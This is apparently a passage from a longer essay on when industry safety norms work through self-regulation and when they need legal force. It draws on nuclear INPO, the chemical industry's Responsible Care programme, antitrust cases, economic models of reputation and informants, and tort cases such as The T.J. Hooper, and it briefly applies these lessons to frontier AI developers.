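The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants with teams that include employees of other operators. James Ellis, who once ran INPO, gave a presentation listing the ways it holds companies to account, including tough language, numerical grades, pressure from the industry and insurance rates. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may encourage plant staff to speak openly but also prevents the public from checking its work. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer also uses INPO's inspections to help decide whom to cover and what to charge.

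Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix the plant's problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh report on its management, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988. It is hard to tell how much INPO's report would have achieved if the plant had still been running.

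INPO also had an advantage that many industries lack. Most electricity companies were local monopolies at the time, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one, and d in the model was close to zero.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies should create a similar body. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depended on its "lowest-performing members". The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would supplement strong federal regulation rather than replace it, and testimony on the commission's findings to the House Natural Resources Committee in January 2011 made the same point.

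Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for groups of AI companies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They think voluntary programmes have an important role, partly because such programmes can use the companies' expertise. Like nuclear operators, AI developers could suffer from each other's accidents. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so a careful developer risks losing more business than a careful nuclear operator did.

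Insurance may also have less influence over AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition gives them good reason to fix common faults that put customers off, such as models presenting invented claims as fact, but much less reason to study rare catastrophes. The paper also argues that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would probably not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous.

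### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

American chemical companies had an image problem too, especially after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nash, who studied US trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes emerged only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. The chemical industry's main association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing accidents and pollution, but until 2002 the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for poor performance.

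| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US company that ran a nuclear plant | Members of the trade association, but not the rest of the industry |
| Who checked | Teams that included staff from other operators | Mainly the companies themselves |
| Consequence of poor performance | Low grades, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | No set penalty |
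| Public regulator | Could shut any plant | Enforced pollution law, but not the programme's codes |

Lenox discusses three problems such a programme can have. Companies with poor records may join because they have the most to gain from a good label (adverse selection), members may make less effort once they have the label (moral hazard), and companies outside the programme may free-ride on the better reputation it brings the industry. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and argued that another approach to regulating the industry would be more effective.

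King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They took the emissions that plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared them with the level expected for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

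Companies chose whether to join, which complicates this comparison. King and Lenox looked at how fast companies improved, so it matters little that members started out dirtier. But companies may have joined because they expected trouble reducing their emissions, in which case they would have improved slowly even if the programme had been useful.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on pollution at the plant under study. For example, conditions at a company's other plants might influence its decision to join without changing what this plant emits. Researchers can then compare plants whose owners were more or less likely to join for reasons unrelated to the plant. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted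 pollution by about 16%, while pollution at all the plants in their sample fell by about 4% a year. The estimate depends on the instruments having no other effect on the plant's pollution, but a company with troubled plants elsewhere might also manage this one badly.

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In a companion paper, also from 2013, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds. The difference may arise because companies have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy their equipment and injure their workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, a programme without sanctions can help companies do what is already in their interest, but it will do little about harm that falls mainly on others.

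Sanctions may also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared programmes run by four trade associations and found that heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care, but that an explicit threat of expulsion could deter such companies from joining a programme. Such a threat protects the value of the label, but it leaves the worst polluters outside the association's control.

The chemical industry changed its programme after this criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to Lenox that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but credited this mostly to public pressure and more efficient production.

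### Why competitors cannot simply punish a holdout

The five careful companies might go further and ask suppliers and customers to stop dealing with the other three. In the United States this could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to shut someone out of a market.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers and textile makers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild inspected shops and set up its own tribunals to hear appeals. It argued that it was protecting its members from copying, but the Court held that the boycott was illegal even if copying was wrong. The Court objected to a private group acting as a kind of government, with its own rules, courts and penalties.

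A safety rationale does not automatically excuse an industry rule from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company complained that a gas industry association had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court allowed the case to proceed.

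An industry can still write a standard, certify products against objective criteria and publish the results, and each company can usually decide on its own whom to deal with. A private group can sometimes expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expulsion from a purchasing cooperative was not automatically illegal, and that it mattered whether the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed. This makes private enforcement difficult, because exclusion hurts a holdout most when the group controls something the holdout needs, which is also when a court is most likely to object.

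Antitrust suspicion of industry safety rules is justified because companies can use the rules against competitors. The makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, did this in 1980, when the association behind the National Electrical Code was about to vote on approving plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The steel companies later claimed that antitrust law did not apply because they were trying to influence a code that governments would adopt, but the Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

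The diamond dealers ran into antitrust law as well. After a 1951 lawsuit over the club's refusal to deal with Germans, the club added a warning against restraining trade to its bylaws. Federal authorities opened an antitrust investigation over its dispute with Rapaport but later dropped it. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* expected oil companies that copied INPO to have more antitrust trouble than nuclear operators, because joint action by regulated utilities raises fewer concerns. Oil companies would also worry about exposing proprietary information to their rivals.

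A government can reduce this risk by authorising the private body and supervising its decisions. Electricity reliability standards, which were once voluntary, are now binding under such an arrangement.

### When companies keep their promises

A public authority can also make companies' promises more reliable without taking over the programme. Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would audit themselves and report their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which plants went on to comply better with the law.

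Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors frequently. They were less likely to keep it if they had poor compliance records, or if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment rather than voluntarily. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. A regulator may therefore get more from self-regulation by watching an industry closely than by forcing reluctant companies to make promises. It can't rely on self-regulation to reform the worst companies, which may well be the three that skip the test in the opening example.

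These results fit what happened at Peach Bottom and in Shasta County, where officials could act when peer pressure failed. Together they support the view that self-regulation works best with a credible public threat behind it, but they don't show how strong the threat must be. INPO and Responsible Care differed in much more than their regulators, because nuclear operators were fewer than chemical companies and hardly competed with each other. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare with its members. US nuclear plants became safer after 1979, but federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

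The Responsible Care studies have a comparison group, but they rely on emissions that companies reported themselves. If joining led companies to measure their pollution more carefully, members could look dirtier than they were. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011) points out that most research on private enforcement in other trades builds its explanations on individual cases, as Bernstein did with diamond dealers and later with grain merchants. Scholars are more likely to notice a private system that has lasted for decades than one that soon collapsed, so these cases may make private enforcement look more dependable than it is.

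## What legal enforcement adds, and what it can displace

The nuclear industry's own inspectors could embarrass a badly run plant, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut it down. Writing a safety norm into law gives a government agency this kind of power over every company in an industry. It also changes what companies expect of one another, what outsiders think of those that comply, and whether people report violations. These side effects can make a penalty much more or much less effective than would be expected from its size.

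### A penalty for companies that never joined

A trade association can expel a member, but it then loses its hold over that company, and it has none over companies that never joined. A law binds all of them. In the free-riding example, where five of the eight companies test and inspectors catch a fifth of violations, a fine of just over 12 would make testing cheaper for the other three. The law also binds the five that already test, so none of them has to worry that another will quietly stop.

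A company facing a fine can still choose to pay it instead of running the test. A public authority can remove that choice by stopping sales until the company has run the test. Under antitrust law, no group of competitors could safely arrange such a ban.

### A common expectation

Economists usually assume that law changes behaviour only through such sanctions. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argues that this overlooks coordination problems, where people need the right expectations about each other more than they need different payoffs. If drivers had no convention about which side of the road to use, a government could create one by announcing "Drive on the right", even with no penalty attached. Each driver would expect the others to keep right and would do the same for his own safety. The announcement makes one of several workable outcomes stand out, and game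 theorists call that outcome a focal point.

Few real situations are this harmonious, so McAdams extends the argument to cases where people want different outcomes but both want to avoid a fight. His example is a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place. A smoking ban leads the smoker to expect the non-smoker to insist that he stop, so he puts out his cigarette even if no official enforces the ban.

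McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested this in the laboratory with a similar game. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when participants could see that a random device had chosen the message. A message from another participant worked significantly better than one from the random device only if that participant had earned the role on merit. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the game did not involve lobbying or lost sales. In a later paper, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, they acknowledge that the theory is exceedingly difficult to test in the field.

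A common rule may also help private enforcement. *What Is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2012) models buyers who can discipline a dishonest seller only by boycotting him together. Because each buyer has his own idea of what counts as wrongful, none can be sure that the others will join. A single public classification of conduct as wrongful or acceptable solves this problem, even if the buyers do all the punishing. Similarly, insurers and customers with different ideas of an adequate safety test could all rely on a legal definition of one.

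An announcement can only do so much. An established convention is itself a focal point, and McAdams doubts that an unenforced order to drive on the left would move people who already drive on the right. He also notes that incentives differ, so the same situation may be a coordination problem for most people and a temptation for a few. Most drivers want to keep to the convention, but some will break it briefly to get a good parking space, ignoring the risk to others. The three obscure companies in the opening example may be like those drivers. Finally, following a rule when others don't can be so harmful that an announcement doesn't reassure anyone. In McAdams's example, pilots might refuse to rely on voluntary coordination because one failure means a crash.

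Governments can also pick the wrong focal point. Gulati, reviewing McAdams's work, warns that official endorsement can lead people to settle on an inferior product or custom, which then becomes entrenched. A legal standard for a safety test could entrench an inferior test if engineers are still working out which tests are useful.

### What a penalty does to reputation

A company may also test because it wants others to regard it as responsible. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model people who differ in how much they care about doing the right thing and who want others to think well of them. Applied to companies, and leaving aside sales lost to rivals, a simple version of their condition for testing is

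v + y + (H − S) > c.

Here v is what the company would pay, out of conviction, to test, y is the expected sanction it avoids by testing, and c is the cost of the test. Outsiders can see which companies test but not each company's v. H is the average v of the companies that test and S is the average v of those that don't, so H − S is the reputation a company gains by testing. Bénabou and Tirole call H honour and S stigma.

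Suppose the eight companies have a v of 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 9, and the most committed ones test first. (These figures are invented, and a one-point better reputation is worth one million dollars.)

| Companies that test | H | S | Reputation gained by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Reputation matters most when testing is rare, because it marks out an exceptional company, or nearly universal, because skipping it marks out a bad one. In between, outsiders learn little from either choice. Bénabou and Tirole prove that this pattern holds generally when most people's values lie near the middle, and conclude that legal incentives should usually be strongest when complying and not complying are both common. An industry where five companies in eight test is in that range.

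If the test costs 8, the five companies with a v of 5 or more will test, because even the least committed of them gets 5 + 3.2 = 8.2. The two with a v of 4 get only 7.2, but an expected sanction of 1 would make them test too. That leaves one holdout, whose reputation is much worse now that it is alone. Testing is therefore worth 8.6 to those two companies even without the sanction, so they would continue if the legislature repealed it. The last holdout would need an expected sanction of more than 2.4 to start testing.

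The effect reverses when few companies comply. If the test costs 12, only the company with a v of 9 runs it. The two companies with a v of 6 would need about 1.4 more to make testing worthwhile. A sanction of 1.4 would not keep them testing, because once they joined, testing would distinguish a company less and its reputational value would fall from 4.6 to 3.2. Keeping them in takes a sanction of 2.8, twice as much. This is a mild form of crowding out, the weakening of a moral or social motive when a legal or financial one is added. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the sanction never reduces overall compliance. For compliance to fall, people must also differ in how much they value money or reputation.

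### What a penalty tells people

A new law can reveal what the government knows. Bénabou and Tirole consider two kinds of information that call for opposite policies. If officials know how common compliance is, a heavy penalty suggests that many people are breaking the norm, which makes breaking it less shameful. A light penalty can then work better, because people infer that nearly everyone already complies. If officials know how much harm a violation does, a heavy penalty suggests that the harm is serious, which makes people who care about others more willing to comply.

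Bénabou and Tirole describe several studies that found such effects. In an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), pairs of players did well only if both made an effort. When the experimenters imposed a penalty for low effort, players tried harder and expected their partners to do the same. When a third person who had watched the previous round chose to impose it, players who had been trying hard inferred that their partner had not and reduced their own effort. Tyran and Feld (2006) tested a penalty too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions to a common fund rose significantly when the players had voted for it, mostly because the vote led them to expect more from each other.

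A harsh testing law could discourage careful companies by leading them to think that their rivals are cheating. The legislature could counter this by publishing how many companies already test, although people may suspect it of publishing only encouraging figures. Open support for the law from most of the industry helps, because it is evidence that other companies intend to comply. Companies are less likely to learn anything about the harm from a strict penalty, because they often know more about their machines than the legislature does.

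### Why a very strict law can lose its informants

Many violations are discovered because someone reports them. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips accounted for 42% of initial fraud detections and law enforcement agencies for only 2%. They ask what happens to this reporting when a law is much stricter than what people normally do.

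In their model, each person or company chooses how far to go in a harmful behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is then paired with another at random. Each has a preferred level but also wants its choice to be close to its partner's. For example, two manufacturers who combine their parts into one product have trouble if one works to a much higher standard than the other. The law sets a maximum level, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come down to it.

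The government detects some violations itself, and a violator's partner can report the rest. A partner who obeys the law wants to report, because reporting brings the violator closer to the partner's own standard and reduces the harm. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, because an investigation would expose both of them. If the government finds 5% of violations on its own and 80% of potential partners obey the law, a violator's chance of being caught is 5% plus 80% of the remaining 95%, or 81%. If only 20% obey, it is 24%. With a fine of 10, the expected sanction falls from 8.1 to 2.4, even though the fine and the number of inspectors stay the same.

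The same law can therefore lead to either full compliance or widespread violation. This resembles the tipping point model, except that informants, rather than lost sales, deter violations. If the fine is large enough, full compliance is the only possible outcome. Below that threshold, a higher fine reduces the number of violators, but those who remain commit more serious violations, because they choose their behaviour in the hope of meeting another violator and the mildest violators now comply.

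Acemoglu and Jackson study timing with a model in which each generation deals with the one before it. Suppose the average preferred level is 0.5 and everyone cares nine times as much about matching a partner as about their own preference. Without a binding law, behaviour lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If the government suddenly sets a maximum of 0.3, older companies are exempt and can report newcomers, but they don't want to. Even an older company at 0.45 is only 0.10 away from a newcomer at 0.55, and reporting would push the newcomer down to 0.3, which is 0.15 away. Newcomers therefore expect no reports and ignore the law. Some later companies obey and report others, but the industry drifts towards the outcome with the lowest compliance.

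If the government instead set the first maximum at 0.44, the company at 0.45 would report violations, because it would rather deal with a newcomer at 0.44 than with one at 0.5. Newcomers would also lose little by obeying. Their behaviour would become the norm that the next generation has to match, and the government could then lower the maximum again. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that a series of such steps can reach the same strict law with everyone complying at every stage.

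Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for cases where the government detects few violations itself and people care a great deal about matching their partners' behavior. Their historical examples fit the theory but don't test it. France banned duelling in 1626, but an earlier draft (Acemoglu and Jackson 2014) cites an estimate of about 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. Their VoxEU summary, *Social norms and enforcement laws*, contrasts this kind of failure with smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas and changed attitudes as they spread to offices. But they also discuss American civil rights laws, which conflicted sharply with norms in the South and still transformed them, because the federal government put enough resources into enforcement. Tightening the law gradually also allows the harm to continue in the meantime.

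If a law requires the test that five of the eight companies already run, those companies' engineers, suppliers and contractors can readily report violations, because they know what a proper test looks like and have nothing to hide. A law that requires far more than any company now does would put all eight in violation and discourage most of those people from reporting. An unrealistic law on another subject, such as a record-keeping rule that every company breaks, can have the same effect, because no company will want to invite inspectors by reporting a rival's missing safety test. Careless companies can also avoid informants by dealing mostly with each other.

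Governments can reward informants or exempt them from punishment, and both increase reporting in the model. The US tax authority pays informants up to 30% of the money it recovers, and once paid $104 million to a former UBS banker.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay with them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, tested whether a fine would stop this. They counted late parents at ten private centres for four weeks. For the next twelve weeks, six of the centres fined parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, less than three dollars at the time. The other four centres served as a control group.

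Lateness rose at the centres that introduced the fine and settled at almost twice its original level. It did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed about their arrangement with the centre. Before the fine, late parents were imposing on a teacher and couldn't be sure what would happen if they did it too often. The fine let parents buy the teacher's extra time at a low price, and removing the fine did not restore their earlier sense of obligation.

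Another possible explanation is that parents learned from the small fine that lateness was not very serious. The results can't easily separate the two explanations. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) explains that the original study recorded only weekly averages for each centre, so it couldn't show whether the same parents came late more often or other parents started coming late. The original study also tested only one small fine, which provides little evidence about the effect of a large one.

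Penalties often don't have this effect. In the experiment by Galbiati and his co-authors, the penalty that the experimenters imposed increased effort. Bénabou and Tirole expect legal incentives to strengthen social pressure for behaviour that most people already regard as normal, such as paying taxes. They expect incentives to displace more of that pressure for exceptional acts, such as risking one's life for a stranger. They cite Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), who compare behaviours that are almost identical except that one is illegal, such as driving with a blood alcohol level just below or just above 0.08%, and find that stigma rises suddenly at the legal limit. Because the behaviours are so similar, the law is probably responsible for the difference. The law adds to disapproval in these cases, unlike the fine in Haifa, which seems to have replaced it.

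The parents had done nothing forbidden once they had paid, but a drunk driver who pays his fine has still broken the law, and the police can take him off the road. Under a safety law, a company is less likely to treat a fine as the price of skipping a test if it must still run the test before it can sell the machine.

A norm can be slow to recover once a law has damaged it. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study of British local taxes by Besley, Jensen and Persson. Before 1990, about 97% of people paid. That year the government introduced an unpopular poll tax, and evasion rose to about 15%. Britain replaced the poll tax in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009.

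### Do companies behave like parents?

Most of this evidence is about parents, taxpayers and volunteers in experiments. A company is more likely than they are to calculate what a violation costs, so it should respond more reliably to a large fine. It may also be quicker to treat a small fine as a business expense. A penalty would displace little goodwill at the three companies that skip the test, at least on this subject.

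Legal enforcement could displace more at the five companies that already test. Their engineers may do more than the written procedure asks because they take pride in the work, and managers may stop funding that extra work once the law defines what is enough. Short and Toffel's study of American plants hints at this effect. Plants that promised to police themselves under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep the promise. But regulators may have threatened the plants they trusted least, and those plants might have broken their promises anyway.

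The theories about reputation and reporting probably carry over better. A company has practical reasons to want a good name, such as attracting staff and customers, and Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for this. Acemoglu and Jackson use workplace safety as one of their examples, with the employee as the informant. However, an employee who reports a violation risks much more than a business partner does, and their basic model assumes that reporting has no downside for the person reporting. When they add one, people stop reporting small violations, so the effective limit is looser than the one in the statute.

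Scholars also disagree about how much law achieves without coercion. In a 2015 book, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that law changes people's decisions almost only where it can coerce them. Nadler (2017), reviewing it alongside McAdams's book from the same year, argues that law can work expressively, mainly by changing the values of the groups people belong to. For a company, those groups might be its engineers' profession or its trade association. If she is right, a law based on a norm that engineers already share will have more influence inside the company than one they regard as foreign. When a company stands to gain a great deal by skipping the test, it is safer to assume that Schauer is right.

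### Matching the law to the problem

Preventing free-riding requires penalties that stay in force, but a coordination problem may need only a clear public rule, a common starting date and a way for companies to see who complies. Publishing test results gives each company confidence that enough of its rivals will test, and makes a good reputation more valuable. If publication doubled the value of a good reputation in the table above, the fifth company's gain would rise from 3.2 to 6.4, and the two companies with a v of 4 would test without any penalty. The law may still need a penalty in reserve, because some companies will wait for a guarantee that they won't be alone in testing.

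A legislature that can't tell whether its problem is coordination or free-riding could start with a penalty large enough to deter free-riding and reduce inspections later. The problem was probably coordination if companies keep testing, and free-riding if violations return. But Haifa and the poll tax suggest that compliance may be hard to restore if such a trial fails, so it would be wise to try it first in one region or on one class of machine.

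## How to judge whether an industry norm deserves legal force

Whether a safety test is worth requiring depends largely on h, its benefit to outsiders. This benefit is very hard to estimate when accidents are rare, so courts, legislators and scholars look for indirect evidence that a norm is worth enforcing.

The number of firms that follow a norm is weak evidence by itself, because a practice can spread by imitation. *Norms in Law and Economics* describes this process, which economists call a cascade. People decide in turn whether to adopt a practice. Each has a private hint about whether it works and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. If the first person adopts it, the second may copy. The third realises that the second person's choice reveals nothing new, and copies too.

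Suppose each hint is right 60% of the time, and the practice was initially as likely to be useful as useless. If five companies adopted it because each had its own favourable hint, the chance that it is useful is 88%. If four of them copied the first, the chance is only 60%. In the opening example, the five companies that test would look the same in both cases.

A practice can also be informative without preventing any harm. In one of the paper's examples, employers pay married workers more because steady workers are more likely to marry. A subsidy for marriage would not make anyone more productive, and employers would lose a useful clue. Similarly, a safety test might never find a fault, but if it is cheap only for companies that are already careful, buyers could use it to recognise them. A law requiring every company to run the test would remove that information.

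### Looking at the incentives behind a norm

Cooter (1996), in *Decentralized Law for a Complex Economy*, proposed that courts judge a norm by the incentives that produced it instead of by its popularity. Under this structural approach, a court first identifies the norms that people in a trade actually follow. It then works out what incentives led them to develop and support those norms. Finally, it asks whether such incentives tend to produce rules that are good for everyone affected. If they do, the court should enforce the norm without trying to calculate its costs and benefits.

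Cooter wants courts to defer to a trade's norms because people in the trade know things that officials don't. In a 1994 article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he compares faith in centralised law to faith in socialism, and argues that an advanced economy produces too many commodities for anyone to manage or regulate. But trades can develop bad norms. Cooter's later survey, *The Law and Economics of Anthropology* (1997), describes an approach in which law corrects failures in the "market for social norms", much as regulation should correct failures in ordinary markets.

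The approach favours deferring to a norm when the people who shape it also bear its burdens and receive its benefits. Traders who sometimes buy and sometimes sell, for example, have little reason to support a rule that favours sellers. Even a good norm may still need a court's help, because punishing a violator burdens the person who does it and benefits everyone else. In *The origin, development, and regulation of norms*, McAdams summarises Cooter's proposal for contract law, under which courts would enforce an industry's underenforced norms if the circumstances make them likely to be efficient.

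Safety norms are a harder case because many of the people they protect have no part in making them. The insurer that wrote the Hartford Standards for boilers had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, and it could lose customers if its rules were needlessly expensive. But an insurer that pays only for buildings and machinery gains nothing from a precaution that saves only lives. A court using the structural approach could presume that such rules did not overburden factory owners, but it could not presume that they protected people adequately.

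The same reasoning applies to the five companies that test. A company that tests voluntarily must expect b to be greater than c, so b + h − c is positive for that company as long as the test doesn't harm outsiders. This inference fails if b comes mainly from taking customers from rivals, and it doesn't extend to the other three companies.

Judges may not be good at this kind of analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* points out that they are poorly placed to identify rules that lead to efficient behaviour, and the same weakness could affect their judgment of incentives. Under the structural approach, they at least have easier questions to answer, because it is usually simpler to find out who pays for an accident than to calculate how many accidents a rule prevents.

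### When a close-knit group gets its own norm wrong

Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, describes the standard hypothesis that efficient norms emerge in close-knit groups of well-informed people with similar resources, provided that their cooperation doesn't harm outsiders. So even optimists about private norms don't claim that a group will protect outsiders. The hypothesis doesn't cover the chemical companies in Responsible Care, because their emissions largely affected outsiders.

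Posner argues that close-knit groups can also fail their own members. They may lack information, act strategically towards each other, or keep a moral tradition that no longer serves them. A norm is also hard to change because it depends on uncoordinated reactions of many people, whereas a legislature has relatively few members, who meet often and can set up committees to study a problem.

The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey as an example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Professional players knew that helmets prevented head injuries, but most played without one. A player who was the only one wearing a helmet might see slightly less well than his opponents, or look timid. Many players could therefore prefer a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet, but still not wear one without that rule. The National Hockey League eventually required helmets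 for players who signed their first contracts after June 1979.

These players knew each other, played against each other repeatedly and bore most of the harm themselves, yet their norm discouraged a useful precaution. McAdams's theory of norms helps explain this. People can often withhold esteem without giving anything up, so even a weak desire for esteem can produce a powerful norm. He adds that people sometimes compete to be heroic, which could make a dangerous habit more attractive.

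The helmet example also shows why a norm's survival is weak evidence in its favour. One test of efficiency that Posner describes is whether a rule would survive competition with other rules, but this works only if the competition favours good rules. Players couldn't easily compare a league with helmets to one without. Similarly, an industry may keep an inadequate safety test for years because no company wants to be the first to pay for a better one.

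Posner thinks legislatures and courts can often do better than group norms, but he also sets out the case against legislatures. An interest group that stands to gain a great deal from a statute will pay for lobbying, while each member of the public loses too little to resist. The league's owners corrected the helmet norm without a statute, so an industry may be able to fix a bad norm by adopting a central rule itself.

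Posner's definition of a norm excludes rules that trade associations write and issue, so his argument applies best to unwritten habits, such as how seriously engineers take a test result. A committee can change a written industry standard faster than a group can change a habit, but companies can also influence a committee more easily.

### Why grain merchants want strict rules in court

Even a norm that works well may stop working when a court enforces it. Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* examined this problem by studying the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade association that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. Members must accept its arbitration, and it can suspend or expel anyone who refuses to comply with a decision.

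The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American sales law, tells courts to interpret a contract in light of what is usual in the trade, how the same parties treated each other under earlier contracts, and how they have behaved under the present one. American courts often let such evidence override the written terms. The grain association's arbitrators come from the industry and know its customs, but Bernstein found that they don't let custom or past conduct change either a written contract or the association's trade rules.

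Bernstein argues that merchants follow different norms at different stages of a relationship. Suppose a contract requires delivery by Friday, but a buyer regularly accepts grain on Monday to keep a good supplier. He is following a relationship-preserving norm. If the supplier later goes out of business owing him grain, they have reached what Bernstein calls an end-game, and he may want to enforce the contract exactly as written. If a court treats his past patience as a change to the contract, he will lose money for having been patient. Buyers who learn of the decision will be less willing to accept late grain.

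So the court would discourage the flexible behaviour it meant to support. Bernstein argues that merchants should be able to choose which of their promises are legally enforceable and which depend only on trust. She developed a broader thesis from her studies of grain, cotton and other trades, which Johnston calls the "Bernstein conjecture" in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms*. The word "conjecture" is apt, because evidence that arbitrators reject custom doesn't directly show how merchants behave when courts accept it.

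A rule copied into law may also work less well without the private system that supported it. Richman argues that merchants' private legal systems exist mainly to make people honour their agreements, and that cheaper or more expert resolution of disputes is a smaller advantage. A merchant expelled from his association loses future business, and a court that borrowed only the association's written rules could not impose that penalty. But courts can enforce agreements between strangers, who may have no future business to lose.

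Governments should therefore distinguish a minimum safety requirement from the informal practices around it. Suppose engineers at the five careful companies tell each other about near misses, on the understanding that nobody will use the information against them. If a statute turned every such conversation into a formal report, companies might tell their engineers to say less. Requiring the pressure test itself would probably do less damage, since an inspector can check whether a company ran it. But the analogy has limits, because a buyer who accepts late grain gives up his own right, whereas a company that lets a rival skip a safety test gives up protection that belongs partly to other people.

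### The tugs that had no working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs on the same route sheltered their tows safely behind the Delaware Breakwater, at least partly because their captains had received weather reports by radio. The owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had not supplied radios, and the captains' own sets on board did not work.

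In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of the barges and the coal claimed that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios. The tugs' owner could reply that companies in the trade did not generally provide them. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against the tugs. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but held that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful new device. Later judges most often quote his sentence "Courts must in the end say what is required", which appears in an extract in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932).

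Hand didn't need to go that far, because in his view the industry had no settled custom. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, and he thought a court could find that the more careful owners were right. He relied on more than the fact that some owners used radios. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable if maintained, and it gave the barges a great deal of protection.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. As an invented example, suppose a radio costs $100 a year and removes a one-in-500 annual chance of losing a barge and cargo worth $100,000. The expected loss is $200 a year, so an owner who doesn't install the radio is negligent. If the chance were one in 2,000, the expected loss would be $50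 a year and the owner could reasonably do without the radio. For rare accidents, P is as uncertain as h.

In *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), Richard Epstein criticised the decision, partly because of how Hand described the facts. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, and one captain had testified that 90% of them had one. Hand saw no custom because the owners usually relied on their crews to bring the radios. If the trial judge was right, the tugs' owner had fallen below custom, and the court could have ruled against the owner without claiming the power to override custom.

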